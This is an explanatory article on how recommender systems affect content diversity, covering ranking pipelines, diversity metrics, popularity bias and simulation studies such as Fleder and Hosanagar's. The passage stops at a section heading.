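# Personalisation and content diversity in recommender systems

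## What does a recommender do, and what counts as diversity?

A recommender system is software that picks and orders items for a user, usually based on records of what people clicked, played or bought. Online shops use recommenders to suggest products, streaming services use them to fill a home page, and social networks use them to arrange a feed. Most large recommenders personalise, which means they use data about each user to choose different items for different users. A best-seller list also recommends items, but it is not personalised because everyone sees the same list.

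Much of what people watch, hear and buy now reaches them through recommenders. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports that Netflix subscribers watched nearly 97 billion hours in the first half of 2026 and that about 80% of that came from recommendations, a share it takes from a 2015 paper on the company's system. Since the late 1990s, researchers have disagreed about how recommenders affect variety, with some expecting them to lead people away from hits and others expecting them to make hits bigger. Part of the disagreement is about facts, but a good part comes from people using "diversity" for different quantities or comparing recommenders with different alternatives.

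### From a log of clicks to a list

A recommender starts with a log of what users do. Netflix records what they play, how long they watch and their thumbs up or down. X (formerly Twitter) records likes, replies, reposts and time spent on a post. Researchers call most of these records implicit feedback, because the user was not trying to rate anything.

X has published much of its code, which makes its "For You" feed the easiest large system to follow step by step. When a user opens the feed, the software first gathers candidate posts. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) examined the 2025 version, which gathered about 1,700 posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. The version released in May (X, 2026) finds strangers' posts by turning the user's history and every post into lists of numbers of the same length, then fetching the posts whose numbers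 match the user's most closely. Filters remove posts that are too old, already seen by the user, or from blocked accounts.

The recommender then scores each remaining post. A model estimates the probability that the user will like it, reply to it, repost it, block its author and so on, and the score is a weighted sum of those probabilities, with negative weights on actions such as blocking. In the 2023 code, a reply counted 27 times as much as a like, according to an analysis that Bekavac and Mayer cite. In August 2026, X published weights that cut the weight of a reply from 13.5 to 5.0, according to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026).

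Changing the weights a recommender gives to likes and replies can change which post ranks higher. Suppose a provocative post has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, while a pretty photograph has a 20% chance of a like and a 0.2% chance of a reply. With a weight of 0.5 on likes and 13.5 on replies, the provocative post scores 0.185 and the photograph 0.127. If the reply weight drops to 5.0 and the like weight stays the same, the provocative post scores 0.10 and the photograph 0.11, so the photograph ranks higher.

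The software then orders the list. X's model scores each post without reference to the other candidates, so sorting by score does little for variety, which depends on the whole list. A separate step in X's code therefore lowers the scores of further posts by an author who already appears. This is a simple case of re-ranking, a final step that reorders candidates to meet a further goal. *E2E-GRec* (2025) describes the same sequence across the industry, in which systems generate candidates, rank them for engagement, and re-rank them for aims such as diversity or revenue.

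Finally, the system logs the new clicks, and engineers retrain the model on them. In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) call this a feedback loop, in which people's choices supply the training data and the trained system influences their next choices.

Published code shows only part of how a recommender works. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where X's running system depends on a model, service, list or setting that the company left out of the release, and the parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. Evidence about effects on variety therefore has to come mostly from experiments and simulations.

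### Collaborative filtering and its successors

Collaborative filtering recommends what people with similar histories chose, without looking at the content. Mooney and Roy described the standard method in *Content-Based Book Recommending Using Learning for Text Categorization* (1999). The system stores many users' preferences, finds people whose preferences correlate with a given reader's, and suggests what those people enjoyed. Amazon's "Customers who bought this also bought" works from similar items instead of similar people.

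Mooney and Roy built a content-based system. Their program collected synopses, reviews and subject terms from Amazon's pages, learned from one reader's ratings which words went with high marks, and ranked the remaining books accordingly. Unlike a pure collaborative filter, it could recommend a book that nobody had rated.

Aridor and colleagues trace the development from item-based collaborative filters to matrix factorisation, deep learning, and then sequence and foundation models. Matrix factorisation compresses the table of who chose what into a short list of numbers for each user and each item, and predicts a match where the two lists agree. Sequence models treat a person's history as an ordered series of events, much as a language model treats text. *Towards Generalizable and Efficient Large-Scale Generative Recommenders* (Xu, Hsiao and Bhattacharya, 2026) describes Netflix's version,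 in which each event becomes one token and a single large network, trained to predict future events, serves many recommendation tasks. Netflix retrains it repeatedly, on about 2 trillion tokens each time. The model can also use a new title's metadata to score it before enough people have watched it, which makes the distinction between collaborative and content-based methods less clear.

Some companies have also merged the steps of recommendation. At Yandex Music, one model replaced more than 15 candidate generators, a pre-ranker and a final ranker, and the number of active users rose by 1.41%, according to *Gryphon-v2* (2026). ByteDance kept separate models for its different products and stages, but one shared model now encodes each user's history once for all of them, according to Zheng's *SepLRM* (2026). *A Survey of Real-World Recommender Systems* (2025) presents single generative models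 as the direction of the whole industry.

These models still learn largely from what people did, often when shown earlier recommendations, so the concerns about variety apply to them too. Specific findings about a collaborative filter from 2005 may not apply.

### Measures of diversity

Individual diversity is how varied one person's consumption is. Aggregate diversity is how evenly total consumption spreads over all items. Retail studies call this sales diversity. In *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, Fleder and Hosanagar (2008) distinguish it from product variety, the number of different things a shop offers. A shop can double its catalogue and still make nearly all its money from the same few titles. Similarity between users is how much different people's choices overlap, and a rise in it is one form of homogenisation.

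A high value for one of these quantities does not guarantee a high value for another. *Recent Advances in Diversified Recommendation* (2019) gives the example of a system that shows every user the same five very different items. Each list is varied, but the system recommends only five items from its entire stock. The quantities also matter to different people. *Fairness and Diversity in Recommender Systems* (2023) links the variety of a single list to the user's satisfaction, and diversity across all lists to fair treatment of suppliers.

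For one person, the crudest measure of diversity is a count of distinct items. For one list, researchers most often use the average dissimilarity between its items, which *A Critical Reexamination of Intra-List Distance and Dispersion* (2023) defines as the average distance over all pairs. The result depends on the chosen distance. If two books of the same genre are at distance 0 and any other pair is at distance 1, a list of two thrillers and a cookbook scores two thirds. Dispersion, the smallest distance between any two items, is 0 for the same list because it contains two thrillers. A distance based on the text of the books would give different scores.

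The usual measure for the whole market is the Gini coefficient, which is based on the Lorenz curve. The curve L(u) gives the share of all sales that comes from the least popular fraction u of items. If every item sells equally, the bottom half brings in half the sales and the curve is a straight diagonal. The more unequal the sales, the further the curve falls below the diagonal. The Gini coefficient is G = 1 − 2∫L(u)du, with u running from 0 to 1, which equals the area between the diagonal and the curve divided by the area under the diagonal. It is 0 when all items have equal shares and close to 1 when a few items account for almost all sales.

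The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squared market shares. It is 1 if a single item has the whole market and 1/n if n items share it equally. The index doesn't show where in the catalogue the sales went, so Aridor and colleagues also sort titles into groups by plays: the top 5% are superstars, the bottom half are the long tail, and everything between is the middle tail.

Researchers usually measure the similarity between two users with the Jaccard index, which is the number of items both consumed divided by the number that at least one of them consumed. Barlacchi and colleagues average it over all pairs of users. *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* (2024) measures taste instead, by placing each item on a genre scale. It defines diversity between users as the variance between their averages, and diversity within users as the average variance of each user's consumption. Two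 people who read entirely different thrillers have a Jaccard index of 0 but nearly the same average on the genre scale.

### Four users and five items

Suppose a shop stocks four niche items and one potential hit, and has four customers. Without recommendations, each customer buys a different niche item four times. With a recommender, each customer buys their niche item twice and the hit twice. The table also includes two variations. With a best-seller list, each customer buys the hit three times and their niche item once. In the swapping case, there is no hit, and each customer buys each of the four niche items once.

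| Case | Distinct items per person | HHI | Gini | Jaccard, any two users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Recommender | 2 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Best-seller list | 2 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| Swapping | 4 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1 |

Every customer has found something new through the recommender, so customers who report this are right. Sales are nevertheless more concentrated. The hit has half the market, so its squared share contributes 0.25 to the HHI, and the four niche items add 0.06. On the Lorenz curve, the least popular 80% of items account for only half of sales. Any two customers previously had no purchases in common, but now share one of the three items they have bought between them.

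The swapping case shows that customers can become more similar without any change in aggregate diversity. Each item sells exactly as often as it did without recommendations, so the HHI and the Gini don't change, but the customers' baskets go from having no overlap to being identical. A study that measured only market shares would find no effect.

These measures have quirks that affect how to read results. The Jaccard index is the same for the recommender and the best-seller list, because it depends on whether people bought an item, not how often. The Gini depends on how many unsold items are counted. If 95 items that nobody buys are added, the Gini rises only from 0.96 without recommendations to 0.965 with the recommender, while adding them leaves the HHI values unchanged. Barlacchi and colleagues also compute a Gini for each individual, over only the items that person has consumed. A customer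 who buys one item four times scores 0, as does one who buys two items twice each, so the recommender in this example would appear to leave individual diversity unchanged.

### Compared with what?

Whether a recommender raises or lowers diversity depends on what it is compared with. In the same row of the table, the HHI is 0.31 with the recommender, which is more concentrated than with no recommendations (0.25) but less than with the best-seller list (0.58). Fleder and Hosanagar note that in real shops, a recommender can raise diversity if it replaces a best-seller list that favours popular items even more, but may lower diversity if the shop had neither tool before. They fix the baseline in advance by defining bias as a comparison of the Gini with the recommender and the Gini without one, all else equal.

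Human editors are another possible baseline. An editor who picks one front page for everybody pushes all visitors towards the same items, so replacing that page with a personalised one could well reduce the overlap between users, even if the personalised page favoured popular items.

Large companies mostly compare a new algorithm with an older one. For 60 days in early 2025, Netflix kept part of a group of 8.5 million subscribers on a frozen copy of its recommender while the others received every update. Aridor and colleagues analyse the gap between the two groups, which reflects about two months of improvements to a mature system and cannot be used to estimate what Netflix would look like with no recommender. A few experiments have included several baselines. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes one by Matt and co-authors, who randomly assigned customers of an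 online music store to collaborative filtering, content-based filtering, a best-seller recommender, random suggestions or no recommendations.

Simulations allow cleaner comparisons, but they rely on assumptions about how people choose. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) compares users on a simulated platform with and without recommended content. Barlacchi and colleagues vary the share of choices that follow the recommender from none to all and compare the simulated populations after two years. They also compare each population with its own past over those two years. Someone can end up with a more varied diet than a person who never follows recommendations, yet a narrower one than they had at the start.

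### The long tail and the fear of bigger hits

The hopeful expectation got its name from *The Long Tail*, an article Chris Anderson wrote for Wired in October 2004 about what happens when shelf space stops being scarce. A physical shop stocks only what enough local people will buy. The music service Rhapsody had no such limit, and listeners streamed every one of its 400,000 most popular tracks at least once a month. But Anderson thought a large catalogue was not enough. MP3.com, which offered mostly unknown bands, failed to find them an audience because it gave listeners no familiar place to start. Hits had to draw people in, and recommendations would then lead them to lesser-known work. On Rhapsody, a Britney Spears fan could get to the Selecter, a 1980s ska band, in three clicks, by way of Pink and No Doubt. Human editors and genre guides had created those links, while Netflix and Amazon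 used collaborative filtering for the same purpose. In his later book, which Fleder and Hosanagar quote, Anderson wrote that filters move people "from the world they know ('hits') to the world they don't ('niches')".

Early sales figures fitted this. *From Niches to Riches*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, estimated that 30% to 40% of Amazon's book sales were of titles that a physical shop would not normally stock. Anderson put more than half of sales outside the top 130,000 titles. Either figure shows that people buy obscure books when they can get them, but neither separates the effect of recommendations, which is what the dispute is about, from the effects of the search box and the size of the catalogue.

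Anderson's best-known example is also ambiguous. *Touching the Void*, a forgotten mountaineering memoir, was nearly out of print when Jon Krakauer's *Into Thin Air* became a best-seller. Amazon suggested the older book to Krakauer's readers, they bought it and praised it, and it came to outsell *Into Thin Air* by more than two to one. Each reader discovered something new, but the software had pointed a very large number of them to the same book, which became a second best-seller.

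The opposite fear, that recommenders make people's choices more alike, is older. Mooney and Roy observed that most library books have few borrowers, and that a collaborative filter cannot effectively recommend a title until enough people have rated it. They concluded that such systems naturally tend to suggest popular titles, "perpetuating homogeneity in reading choices". They made this point in passing and did not test it, and Fleder and Hosanagar later set out to examine it formally.

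Anderson also had a different alternative to collaborative filtering in mind than Mooney and Roy did. Anderson's was Wal-Mart, which he said had to sell at least 100,000 copies of a CD to make carrying it worthwhile. Mooney and Roy's was a program that matched a book's text to one reader's ratings and needed no data from other readers. A collaborative filter could easily offer more variety than Wal-Mart's racks and less than that program.

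## Why do recommenders lean towards what is already popular?

Recommenders tend to show popular items more often than users' tastes justify, which researchers call popularity bias. One of several reasons is the shortage of ratings that Mooney and Roy noticed.

The comparison with tastes matters because popularity is uneven even without a recommender. Some products are better, cheaper or more heavily advertised than others, and some songs appeal to more people. Klimashevskaia, Jannach and colleagues (2023) reviewed 123 papers in *A survey on popularity bias in recommender systems* and call this initial skew the natural bias in the data. They worry about the bias that recommenders add to it.

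Researchers do not agree on how to measure the popularity that a recommender adds. *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues, 2026) finds that some papers measure how popular the recommended items are, others how unevenly recommendations spread over the catalogue, and others how far a user's recommendations differ in popularity from what that user already consumes. Only the last takes account of individual taste. Its simplest version, popularity lift, is the average popularity of the recommended items minus that of the items in the user's history, divided by the average for the history. If the songs a listener has played average 1,000 plays and the recommended songs average 1,500, the lift is 0.5. Averages can mislead, though, because someone who loves both chart hits and obscure jazz but is recommended only moderately popular songs can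 have a lift of zero.

### Little data on new items

A recommender has to estimate how likely people are to click on an item, but it has very little data on new items, so their raw click rates are unreliable. About a quarter of items with a true click rate of 10% will get two or more clicks in their first ten impressions (an impression is one showing of an item to one user). A system that ranked by raw rates would put these lucky items near the top. A common remedy is to start every item with some imaginary data, called a prior, and let the real data gradually outweigh it.

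Suppose the prior is worth 100 impressions at a 10% click rate, which is 10 clicks. An item's estimated click rate is then (10 + clicks) / (100 + impressions). A new item with 2 clicks in 10 impressions gets 12/110, or 10.9%. A familiar item with 1,200 clicks in 10,000 impressions gets 1,210/10,100, or 12.0%. The familiar item ranks first, even if the new item's true click rate is 20%.

More impressions would fix the mistake. With a true rate of 20%, the new item would average 5 clicks in 25 impressions, and its estimate would then be 15/125, just above the familiar item's. So it needs only about 15 more impressions. But a system that always shows the item with the highest estimate never provides them, and instead keeps showing the familiar item, for which it already has nearly all the data it needs.

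This prior favours items with plenty of data and above-average rates, and popular items usually have both. It doesn't favour popularity itself, since an item nobody has seen gets an estimate of 10%, ahead of any familiar item with a lower rate. Other priors are less neutral. In the model that Aridor and colleagues use for Netflix, the score of a title with little data falls back on its overall popularity.

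Matrix factorisation also favours popular items, because training pulls an item's list of numbers, or vector, towards the vectors of the people who chose it. Thousands of people together look much like the average user, so a popular item's vector points towards the average user and the item scores fairly well with almost everyone. An item chosen by only five people gets a vector that reflects their particular tastes. *Rethinking Popularity Bias in Collaborative Filtering via Analytical Vector Decomposition* (2025) finds that trained item vectors line up along one main direction, and that an item's position along it tracks its popularity.

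Short vectors make popularity bias worse. *How Do Recommendation Models Amplify Popularity Bias?* (2024) compares models with vectors of different lengths and finds that popularity affects the ranking more when the vectors are shorter. A short vector has room for only the strongest patterns in the data, and general popularity is usually among them. Recommenders built on language models might avoid some of this bias because they can use an item's description, but *Bridging Semantic Understanding and Popularity Bias with LLMs* (2026) describes research on their popularity bias as underdeveloped.

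### Clicks that earlier exposure made possible

People mostly choose from what they have seen. Suppose two items both get clicks 10% of the time, but the system has shown one 10,000 times and the other 100 times. The first will have 1,000 clicks and the second 10. A model that learns from click counts will treat the first as a hundred times more popular, although the whole gap comes from past showings. If the system then shows items in proportion to their clicks, the gap persists, and an early lead gained by luck can last.

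Ratings also favour popular items. Klimashevskaia and colleagues point out that people tend to rate things they like, and that popular items are often good enough to earn a high rating, so successfully recommending a popular item produces more favourable data about it. "Frequently bought together" suggestions have the same bias because the pairs with the most evidence usually include a best-seller.

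The tests that engineers use to pick a model can add to the bias. A common method is to hide some of each user's recorded choices, let each model recommend items, and count how many recommendations match the hidden choices. A model gets no credit for recommending a book that the user would have loved but never came across. The score is also an average over users, most of whom like popular things, so a list of best-sellers can score surprisingly well. How much this distorts the choice between models is less clear. *Recommender Systems* (2023), a primer, cites experiments in which tests on skewed data largely agreed with tests on unbiased data.

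### Position on the page

Users pay more attention to items near the top of a list, so those items collect more clicks than equally appealing items lower down. Unless engineers correct for position, the next model will treat the extra clicks as a sign of quality.

Tucker and Zhang (2011), in *How Does Popularity Information Affect Choices?*, analysed an experiment that helps show how much popularity rankings and click counts affect what people click. A website listing wedding vendors in a New England state had always sorted them alphabetically. For two months in 2006, it sorted bridal shops by past clicks and showed each shop's click count, sorted caterers by past clicks without showing the counts, and left florists in alphabetical order. The average bridal shop had received 338 clicks in the two months before the test. A bridal shop one standard deviation more popular than average gained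 about 31 extra clicks during it relative to florists, and about 15 relative to caterers. The comparison with caterers is imprecise, but it suggests that roughly half of the advantage came from a higher place on the page and the rest from the visible counts.

### Engagement as the goal

Most recommenders rank items by predicted engagement, such as the chance that a user will click, play or buy. A click counts the same whether the user finds the item mildly amusing or has wanted something like it for years.

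Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, work out the consequences in a simple model. The system shows two items on each visit, and the user picks one or neither. Popular items have the same value for everyone, say 1. Niche items are worth (1 − p)/p to a small fraction p of users and −1 to the rest, so their average value is zero. If p is 10%, fans value a niche item at 9. Users' choices are partly random.

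With these numbers, showing two popular items leads to a choice on 84% of visits. If the system replaces one of them with a niche item, the figure rises to nearly 100% for fans but falls to 76% for everyone else, averaging 78%. The system would learn who the fans are but lose clicks in the meantime. Besbes and colleagues prove that, for any given weight on future engagement, if fans are rare enough, the engagement-maximising policy is to always show everyone only popular items. Such a system never learns who the fans are, and its log contains no evidence that it is missing them.

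They also calculate the effect of an alternative policy, which starts with one item of each kind and drops the niche one for users who don't seem to want it. For a platform that gives a lot of weight to the future (a discount factor of 0.99 per visit), this policy reduces engagement by 0.12% and raises users' total benefit by 53%. The 53% gain depends heavily on the assumption that fans are more enthusiastic the rarer they are, so that when p is 1%, a niche item is worth 99 to a fan. If there were a ceiling on enthusiasm, the gain would shrink towards zero as fans became rarer. The direction of the result is more robust, as it also appears in simulations where niche tastes follow a smoother distribution and the platform does not know that distribution in advance.

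### Trending lists

A trending list selects topics that are already popular and makes them more popular. Twitter's list showed everyone in a region the same topics, chosen because their volume of posts was rising above the norm. The effect of such a list is hard to measure because topics usually trend for outside reasons, such as a football match, that would make people post anyway.

In *Effects of Algorithmic Trend Promotion*, Schlessinger, Garimella and colleagues (2023) studied fake trends to estimate how much the trending list increases a hashtag's use. In Turkey, attackers used tens of thousands of hijacked accounts to post the same hashtag at once, then deleted the posts seconds later. The hashtag trended with almost no genuine activity. In India, volunteers for a political party copied and pasted prepared tweets at an agreed time. After removing the fake posts and allowing for hashtags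 that spread between people who follow each other, Schlessinger and colleagues estimated that appearing on the list raised the number of new tweets by 60% to 130% within five minutes, which was only about one extra tweet a minute. The list also reached people who had not seen the hashtag from anyone they followed, so it widened what those users saw while concentrating attention on a few topics.

### The Music Lab experiment

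Users themselves add to popularity bias when they can see what other people chose. The best-known evidence is the Music Lab experiment, reported in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006). The researchers built a website offering 48 songs by unknown bands and recruited 14,341 people, mostly from a site popular with American teenagers. Participants could listen to any song, had to rate each one they played, and could then download it for free.

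The site randomly assigned a fifth of the participants to an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others went into eight separate "worlds" of about 700 people each, where they could also see how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in each world. The independent group's downloads measured each song's appeal without social influence, and the eight worlds let the researchers run the same market eight times.

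They ran the experiment twice. In the first version, the songs appeared in a grid in random order, with their download counts beside them. In the second, the social-influence worlds listed the songs in a single column, with the most downloaded at the top.

In both versions, downloads were more unequal, by the Gini coefficient, in all eight worlds than in the independent group, and the second version increased the inequality. Outcomes were also less predictable. A song's market share differed more between worlds than between two random halves of the independent group, and sorting by popularity increased this variation. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

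The comparison between the two versions can't separate the effect of the songs' position from that of more noticeable counts, because sorting changed both. The first group was also 36% female and the second 74%, though Salganik and colleagues doubt that this mattered much. The more important limit for recommenders is that Music Lab did not personalise anything. Everyone in a world saw the same counts, so the result shows the effect of a best-seller list compared with no popularity information.

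In a follow-up with 12,207 participants, the researchers inverted the ranking so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. *Leading the Herd Astray* reports that the false popularity became real over time for most songs, but the inversion did not hold for the market as a whole.

### When popularity information helps niche sellers

The wedding website produced a different pattern. Tucker and Zhang start from the idea that an item can be popular because it is good or because it suits many people. In their example, a business student sees 90 people enrolled in a strategy course and 89 in a course on stochastic models. The second number is more impressive because far fewer students would take that course by default.

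To test this, they classed vendors in towns of fewer than 50,000 people as having narrow appeal, since a small-town shop is convenient for fewer brides. Among bridal shops one standard deviation more popular than average, displaying the counts and sorting by them brought the narrow-appeal shops about 67 extra clicks relative to florists, and the broad-appeal shops about 23. Across all bridal shops, clicks rose for small-town vendors and fell for the others. The opposite happened with caterers, which the site had sorted by popularity without showing the counts, so small-town shops seem to have benefited from the display of the counts.

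The website assigned the new format to a whole category, so anything else that made small-town bridal shops more attractive that summer could be mistaken for an effect of the counts. Tucker and Zhang repeated the analysis with only one week on either side of the change and still found a benefit, though a smaller one. They measured clicks, not bookings. Their result also applies to vendors that are equally popular, and narrow-appeal vendors have a harder time getting the same number of clicks.

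The results of Music Lab and the wedding experiment are compatible. Aridor and colleagues read them as showing that popularity information strengthens superstars when tastes are alike but can help niche products when tastes differ. What people know about a product's audience probably matters too. A bride could see which town a shop was in and judge its clicks accordingly. Music Lab's participants saw only the names of a band and a song, which gave them little idea of how many people the song was meant for, so they could only take a high count as a sign of quality.

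### When a popular item is a good recommendation

Popularity carries information about quality. In Music Lab, songs that did well among listeners who couldn't see download counts also did better on average in the groups that could. Popular items are especially useful when a recommender knows nothing about a new user, and a few familiar titles can persuade people that the rest of the list is worth a look. Klimashevskaia and colleagues note that lists of very obscure items can put users off, and that Netflix has deliberately given some weight to overall popularity in its rankings.

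They therefore propose using the term "popularity bias" only when focusing on popular items limits a system's value or harms someone. By that standard, much of the research has not shown a problem. Many researchers assume that recommending popular items is bad in itself and test their remedies on film ratings, where the harm is not obvious. User studies and field tests are very rare in the work they reviewed. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) likewise notes that researchers have evaluated many of the remedies only offline, on past data.

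Schirmer and colleagues would instead match the popularity of recommendations to that of each user's past choices, which a platform can measure from its logs without first proving harm. They argue that platforms have a commercial reason to do this, and that smaller creators, whose income usually depends on how much people consume their work, would benefit as a side effect. A weakness of this standard is that earlier recommendations helped shape those choices, so if a biased system has recommended hits to someone for years, that person will appear to prefer hits.

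Shared hits also have a value that doesn't depend on their quality. People like to talk about what they have watched, which requires at least two of them to have watched the same thing. The HHI measures this overlap, because it is also the chance that two randomly chosen plays are of the same title. If 100 shows have equal audiences, the chance is 1%. If one show takes half of all plays and the other 99 split the rest equally, it is about 25%. A higher HHI therefore indicates less variety, but also that strangers can more easily find something to talk about. For this purpose, it hardly matters whether the hit is the best show or one that got lucky early on, as Music Lab suggests is possible.

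The value of platform-wide hits to viewers depends on whom they talk to. YouTube replaced its single Trending list with separate charts for different categories in July 2025. Social Media Today quotes the company as saying that in 2015 one list could capture the videos "that everyone was talking about", whereas trends now come from many different fandoms. Goncalves and Ng archived the list's last three years in *Global YouTube Trending Dataset (2022–2025)* and regard the list as a rare common baseline for studying public attention. Viewers may miss it less than researchers do, because two friends in the same fandom can have plenty of videos in common even if two random users have almost no chance of sharing one.

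## How can people discover more while everyone's choices converge?

In the shop with four customers, everyone found something new and sales still became more concentrated, but only because the example assumed that all four would like the same hit. Fleder and Hosanagar asked whether an ordinary collaborative filter would produce this pattern by itself, starting from customers with different tastes. The final version of their paper, published in *Management Science* in 2009, contains two models. One has only two products, and its results can be worked out by hand. The other simulates a small shop running real recommendation algorithms.

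### Two products and a lucky lead

Customers arrive one at a time, and each buys one of two products, w or b. Without a recommendation, a customer buys w with probability p. The shop recommends whichever product has sold more so far among similar customers, and a customer follows the recommendation with probability r. Otherwise, the customer buys what they would have bought without it.

If w is ahead, the shop recommends it. The next customer may buy w by following the recommendation, with probability r, or by ignoring it and preferring w, with probability p(1 − r), so the total probability is p(1 − r) + r. If b is ahead, the shop recommends b, and only a customer who ignores the recommendation and prefers w will buy w, so the probability is p(1 − r). If sales are tied, the shop picks its recommendation at random, and the probability is p(1 − r) + r/2.

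The share of sales that goes to w can settle only at the first two of these probabilities. Once w is ahead for good, every later customer buys it with probability p(1 − r) + r, so its share approaches that number, just as the share of heads in repeated coin tosses approaches the coin's probability of landing heads. If b stays ahead, w's share approaches p(1 − r). A product can stay ahead only if its own share settles above one half, so a lasting lead for w requires p(1 − r) + r > 1/2, and one for b requires p(1 − r) < 1/2.

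Suppose 70% of customers prefer product w and half of all customers follow recommendations, so p = 0.70 and r = 0.50. The share of sales that goes to w then approaches either 0.35 + 0.50 = 0.85 or 0.35, and neither matches the 70% of customers who prefer it.

From a tie, w takes the next sale with probability 0.60. While w leads, it gets each sale with probability 0.85. By a standard result on random walks, the chance that a lead of one sale ever disappears is then 0.15/0.85, or about 0.18. So from any tie, w goes ahead and stays there with probability 0.60 × 0.82 = 0.49. For b, which gets each sale with probability 0.65 while it leads, the same calculation gives 0.40 × (1 − 0.35/0.65) = 0.18. In the remaining third of cases, sales tie again and the process repeats. In the long run, w therefore wins with probability 0.49/(0.49 + 0.18), or about 0.73, and b wins with probability 0.27.

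For two products, the Gini coefficient is the distance of w's share from one half. Without a recommender it is 0.20. With one, it is 0.35 if w wins and 0.15 if b wins, which averages to about 0.30. Sales are therefore more concentrated on average, although in about a quarter of cases the recommender makes them more evenly split. Across both outcomes, w's expected share is 0.71, almost exactly what it would have been without the recommender. The recommender's main effect is to move each individual market away from its customers' preferences.

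Luck matters more when preferences are weak and recommendations are strong. With p = 0.55 and r = 0.75, w ends up with either 89% or 14% of sales, and by the formula b has a 48% chance of winning even though most customers prefer w. The expected Gini rises from 0.05 to 0.38. A second run of the same market could easily produce the other winner, just as the same songs did better or worse in different Music Lab worlds.

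Strong preferences protect against this. With p = 0.90 and r = 0.25, b cannot keep a lead, and w's share always settles at about 0.93. At p = 0.70, b can keep a lead only if r is above about 0.29. Fleder and Hosanagar calculate that expected concentration rises for nearly every combination of p and r. The exceptions are extreme, such as a product that everyone prefers in a shop whose recommendations almost everyone follows. They attribute these exceptions mostly to an arbitrary starting point of one sale for each product.

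The model covers only one group of similar customers, though, so its results may not hold for the whole market. Suppose there are two equally large groups, one in which 90% prefer w and one in which 90% prefer b, and r is 0.25 in both. If the shop recommends each group's preferred product, w gets 92.5% of sales in one group and 7.5% in the other. Each product still has half the market, but choices become more alike within groups and less alike between them. Two customers from the same group now make the same choice 86% of the time instead of 82%, while two from different groups do so 14% of the time instead of 18%. Whether the whole market converges depends on how much the groups overlap, which we can't determine from a model with one group and two products.

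### Fifty customers and fifty products

Fleder and Hosanagar's simulation allows for different tastes, and the groups form from the data. It scatters 50 customers and 50 products at random over a two-dimensional map, and the closer a product is to a customer, the more the customer likes it. Customers and products are both densest around the middle, so central products suit many people and outlying ones suit few.

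Customers can only buy products they know about. At the start, each customer knows about six on average, mostly central products that mass advertising might have introduced, plus a few close to their own position. The recommender's first effect is to make customers permanently aware of the products it suggests.

In each round, every customer buys one product or nothing. The choice follows a logit model, a standard tool in marketing in which customers are more likely, but not certain, to choose better options. A product's weight is 1/distance¹⁰, buying nothing counts as a product at distance 0.75, and the chance of choosing an option is its share of the total weight. A customer who knows two products, at distances 0.5 and 0.6, buys the nearer one 85% of the time, the other 14% of the time, and nothing 1% of the time. Fleder and Hosanagar chose an exponent of 10 because it produces a Gini coefficient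 of 0.72 without recommendations, close to published estimates for an online clothing retailer, debut albums and online bookselling.

The second effect is salience. A recommended product is in front of the customer and easy to click, so the model multiplies its weight by e^δ for that one choice. In the main case δ is 5, which makes the multiplier about 148. In the example, recommending the product at distance 0.6 raises the chance that the customer buys it from 14% to 96%. An unfamiliar product at distance 1 has an 11% chance if the system recommends it, compared with less than 0.1% if the customer knew about it without a recommendation.

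The standard filter recommends the product that a group of similar customers has bought most. A second filter divides each product's purchases within the group by its sales in the whole shop, because people in the industry told Fleder and Hosanagar that recommending what everybody already knows is pointless. Suppose a customer's group has bought a thriller 30 times and a memoir 10 times, while the whole shop has sold 300 copies of the thriller and 40 of the memoir. The standard filter recommends the thriller, but the second scores them 0.10 and 0.25 and recommends the memoir.

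The simulated shop runs for a period without recommendations and then for an equal period with them. Fleder and Hosanagar repeated this on 1,000 random maps for each recommender, including several deliberately crude recommenders added for comparison.

| What the shop recommends | Average Gini |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.72 |
| Standard filter | 0.81 |
| Filter that discounts popularity | 0.74 |
| The best-selling product | 0.81 |
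| The five best-selling products | 0.85 |
| The median-selling product | 0.61 |
| The lowest-selling product | 0.45 |

Both filters make sales more concentrated on average. The discounting filter's average increase was small, and sales became less concentrated in 17% of its runs. The discount's effect also depends on where the system applies it. When the system used it only to decide which customers are similar, the Gini was 0.81, the same as with no discount.

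Surprisingly, a personalised filter concentrates sales just as much as recommending the single best-seller to everyone. Many customers ignore the best-seller because no product suits everyone. The filter instead recommends a popular product closer to each customer's tastes, so more customers accept the recommendation. These recommendations still favour products that already sell well.

### More for each person, less variety overall

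The best-known result in Fleder and Hosanagar's paper comes from the discounting filter. Individual diversity rose with the filter: the number of products the average customer knew went from 5.98 to 6.79, and the number of different products they bought went from 1.67 to 1.83. But aggregate diversity fell, as the Gini coefficient rose from 0.72 to 0.74.

As with the four customers, the new purchases go to products that already sell. Each customer finds something new to them that other customers found earlier.

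Fleder and Hosanagar also plotted each product's market share before and after recommendations. With the standard filter, products with large shares mostly gained and those with small shares mostly lost, though some middling sellers became big ones. Purchases also became more correlated across customers.

The standard filter fits the slogan less well. Customers also learned about more products with it, 6.33 on average, but they bought fewer different ones, 1.47 instead of 1.67. People could still think it had broadened their horizons if they judge by the products they have heard of and not by what they buy.

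The individual gains are also small, at 0.16 extra products per person, or about one more for every six customers. The Gini rises by only 0.02. The simulation is good evidence that the two kinds of diversity can move in opposite directions under a realistic algorithm, but much weaker evidence of how far they do so in real shops. Hosanagar later investigated that question with Dokyun Lee in a field experiment at an online retailer.

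### Informing and persuading

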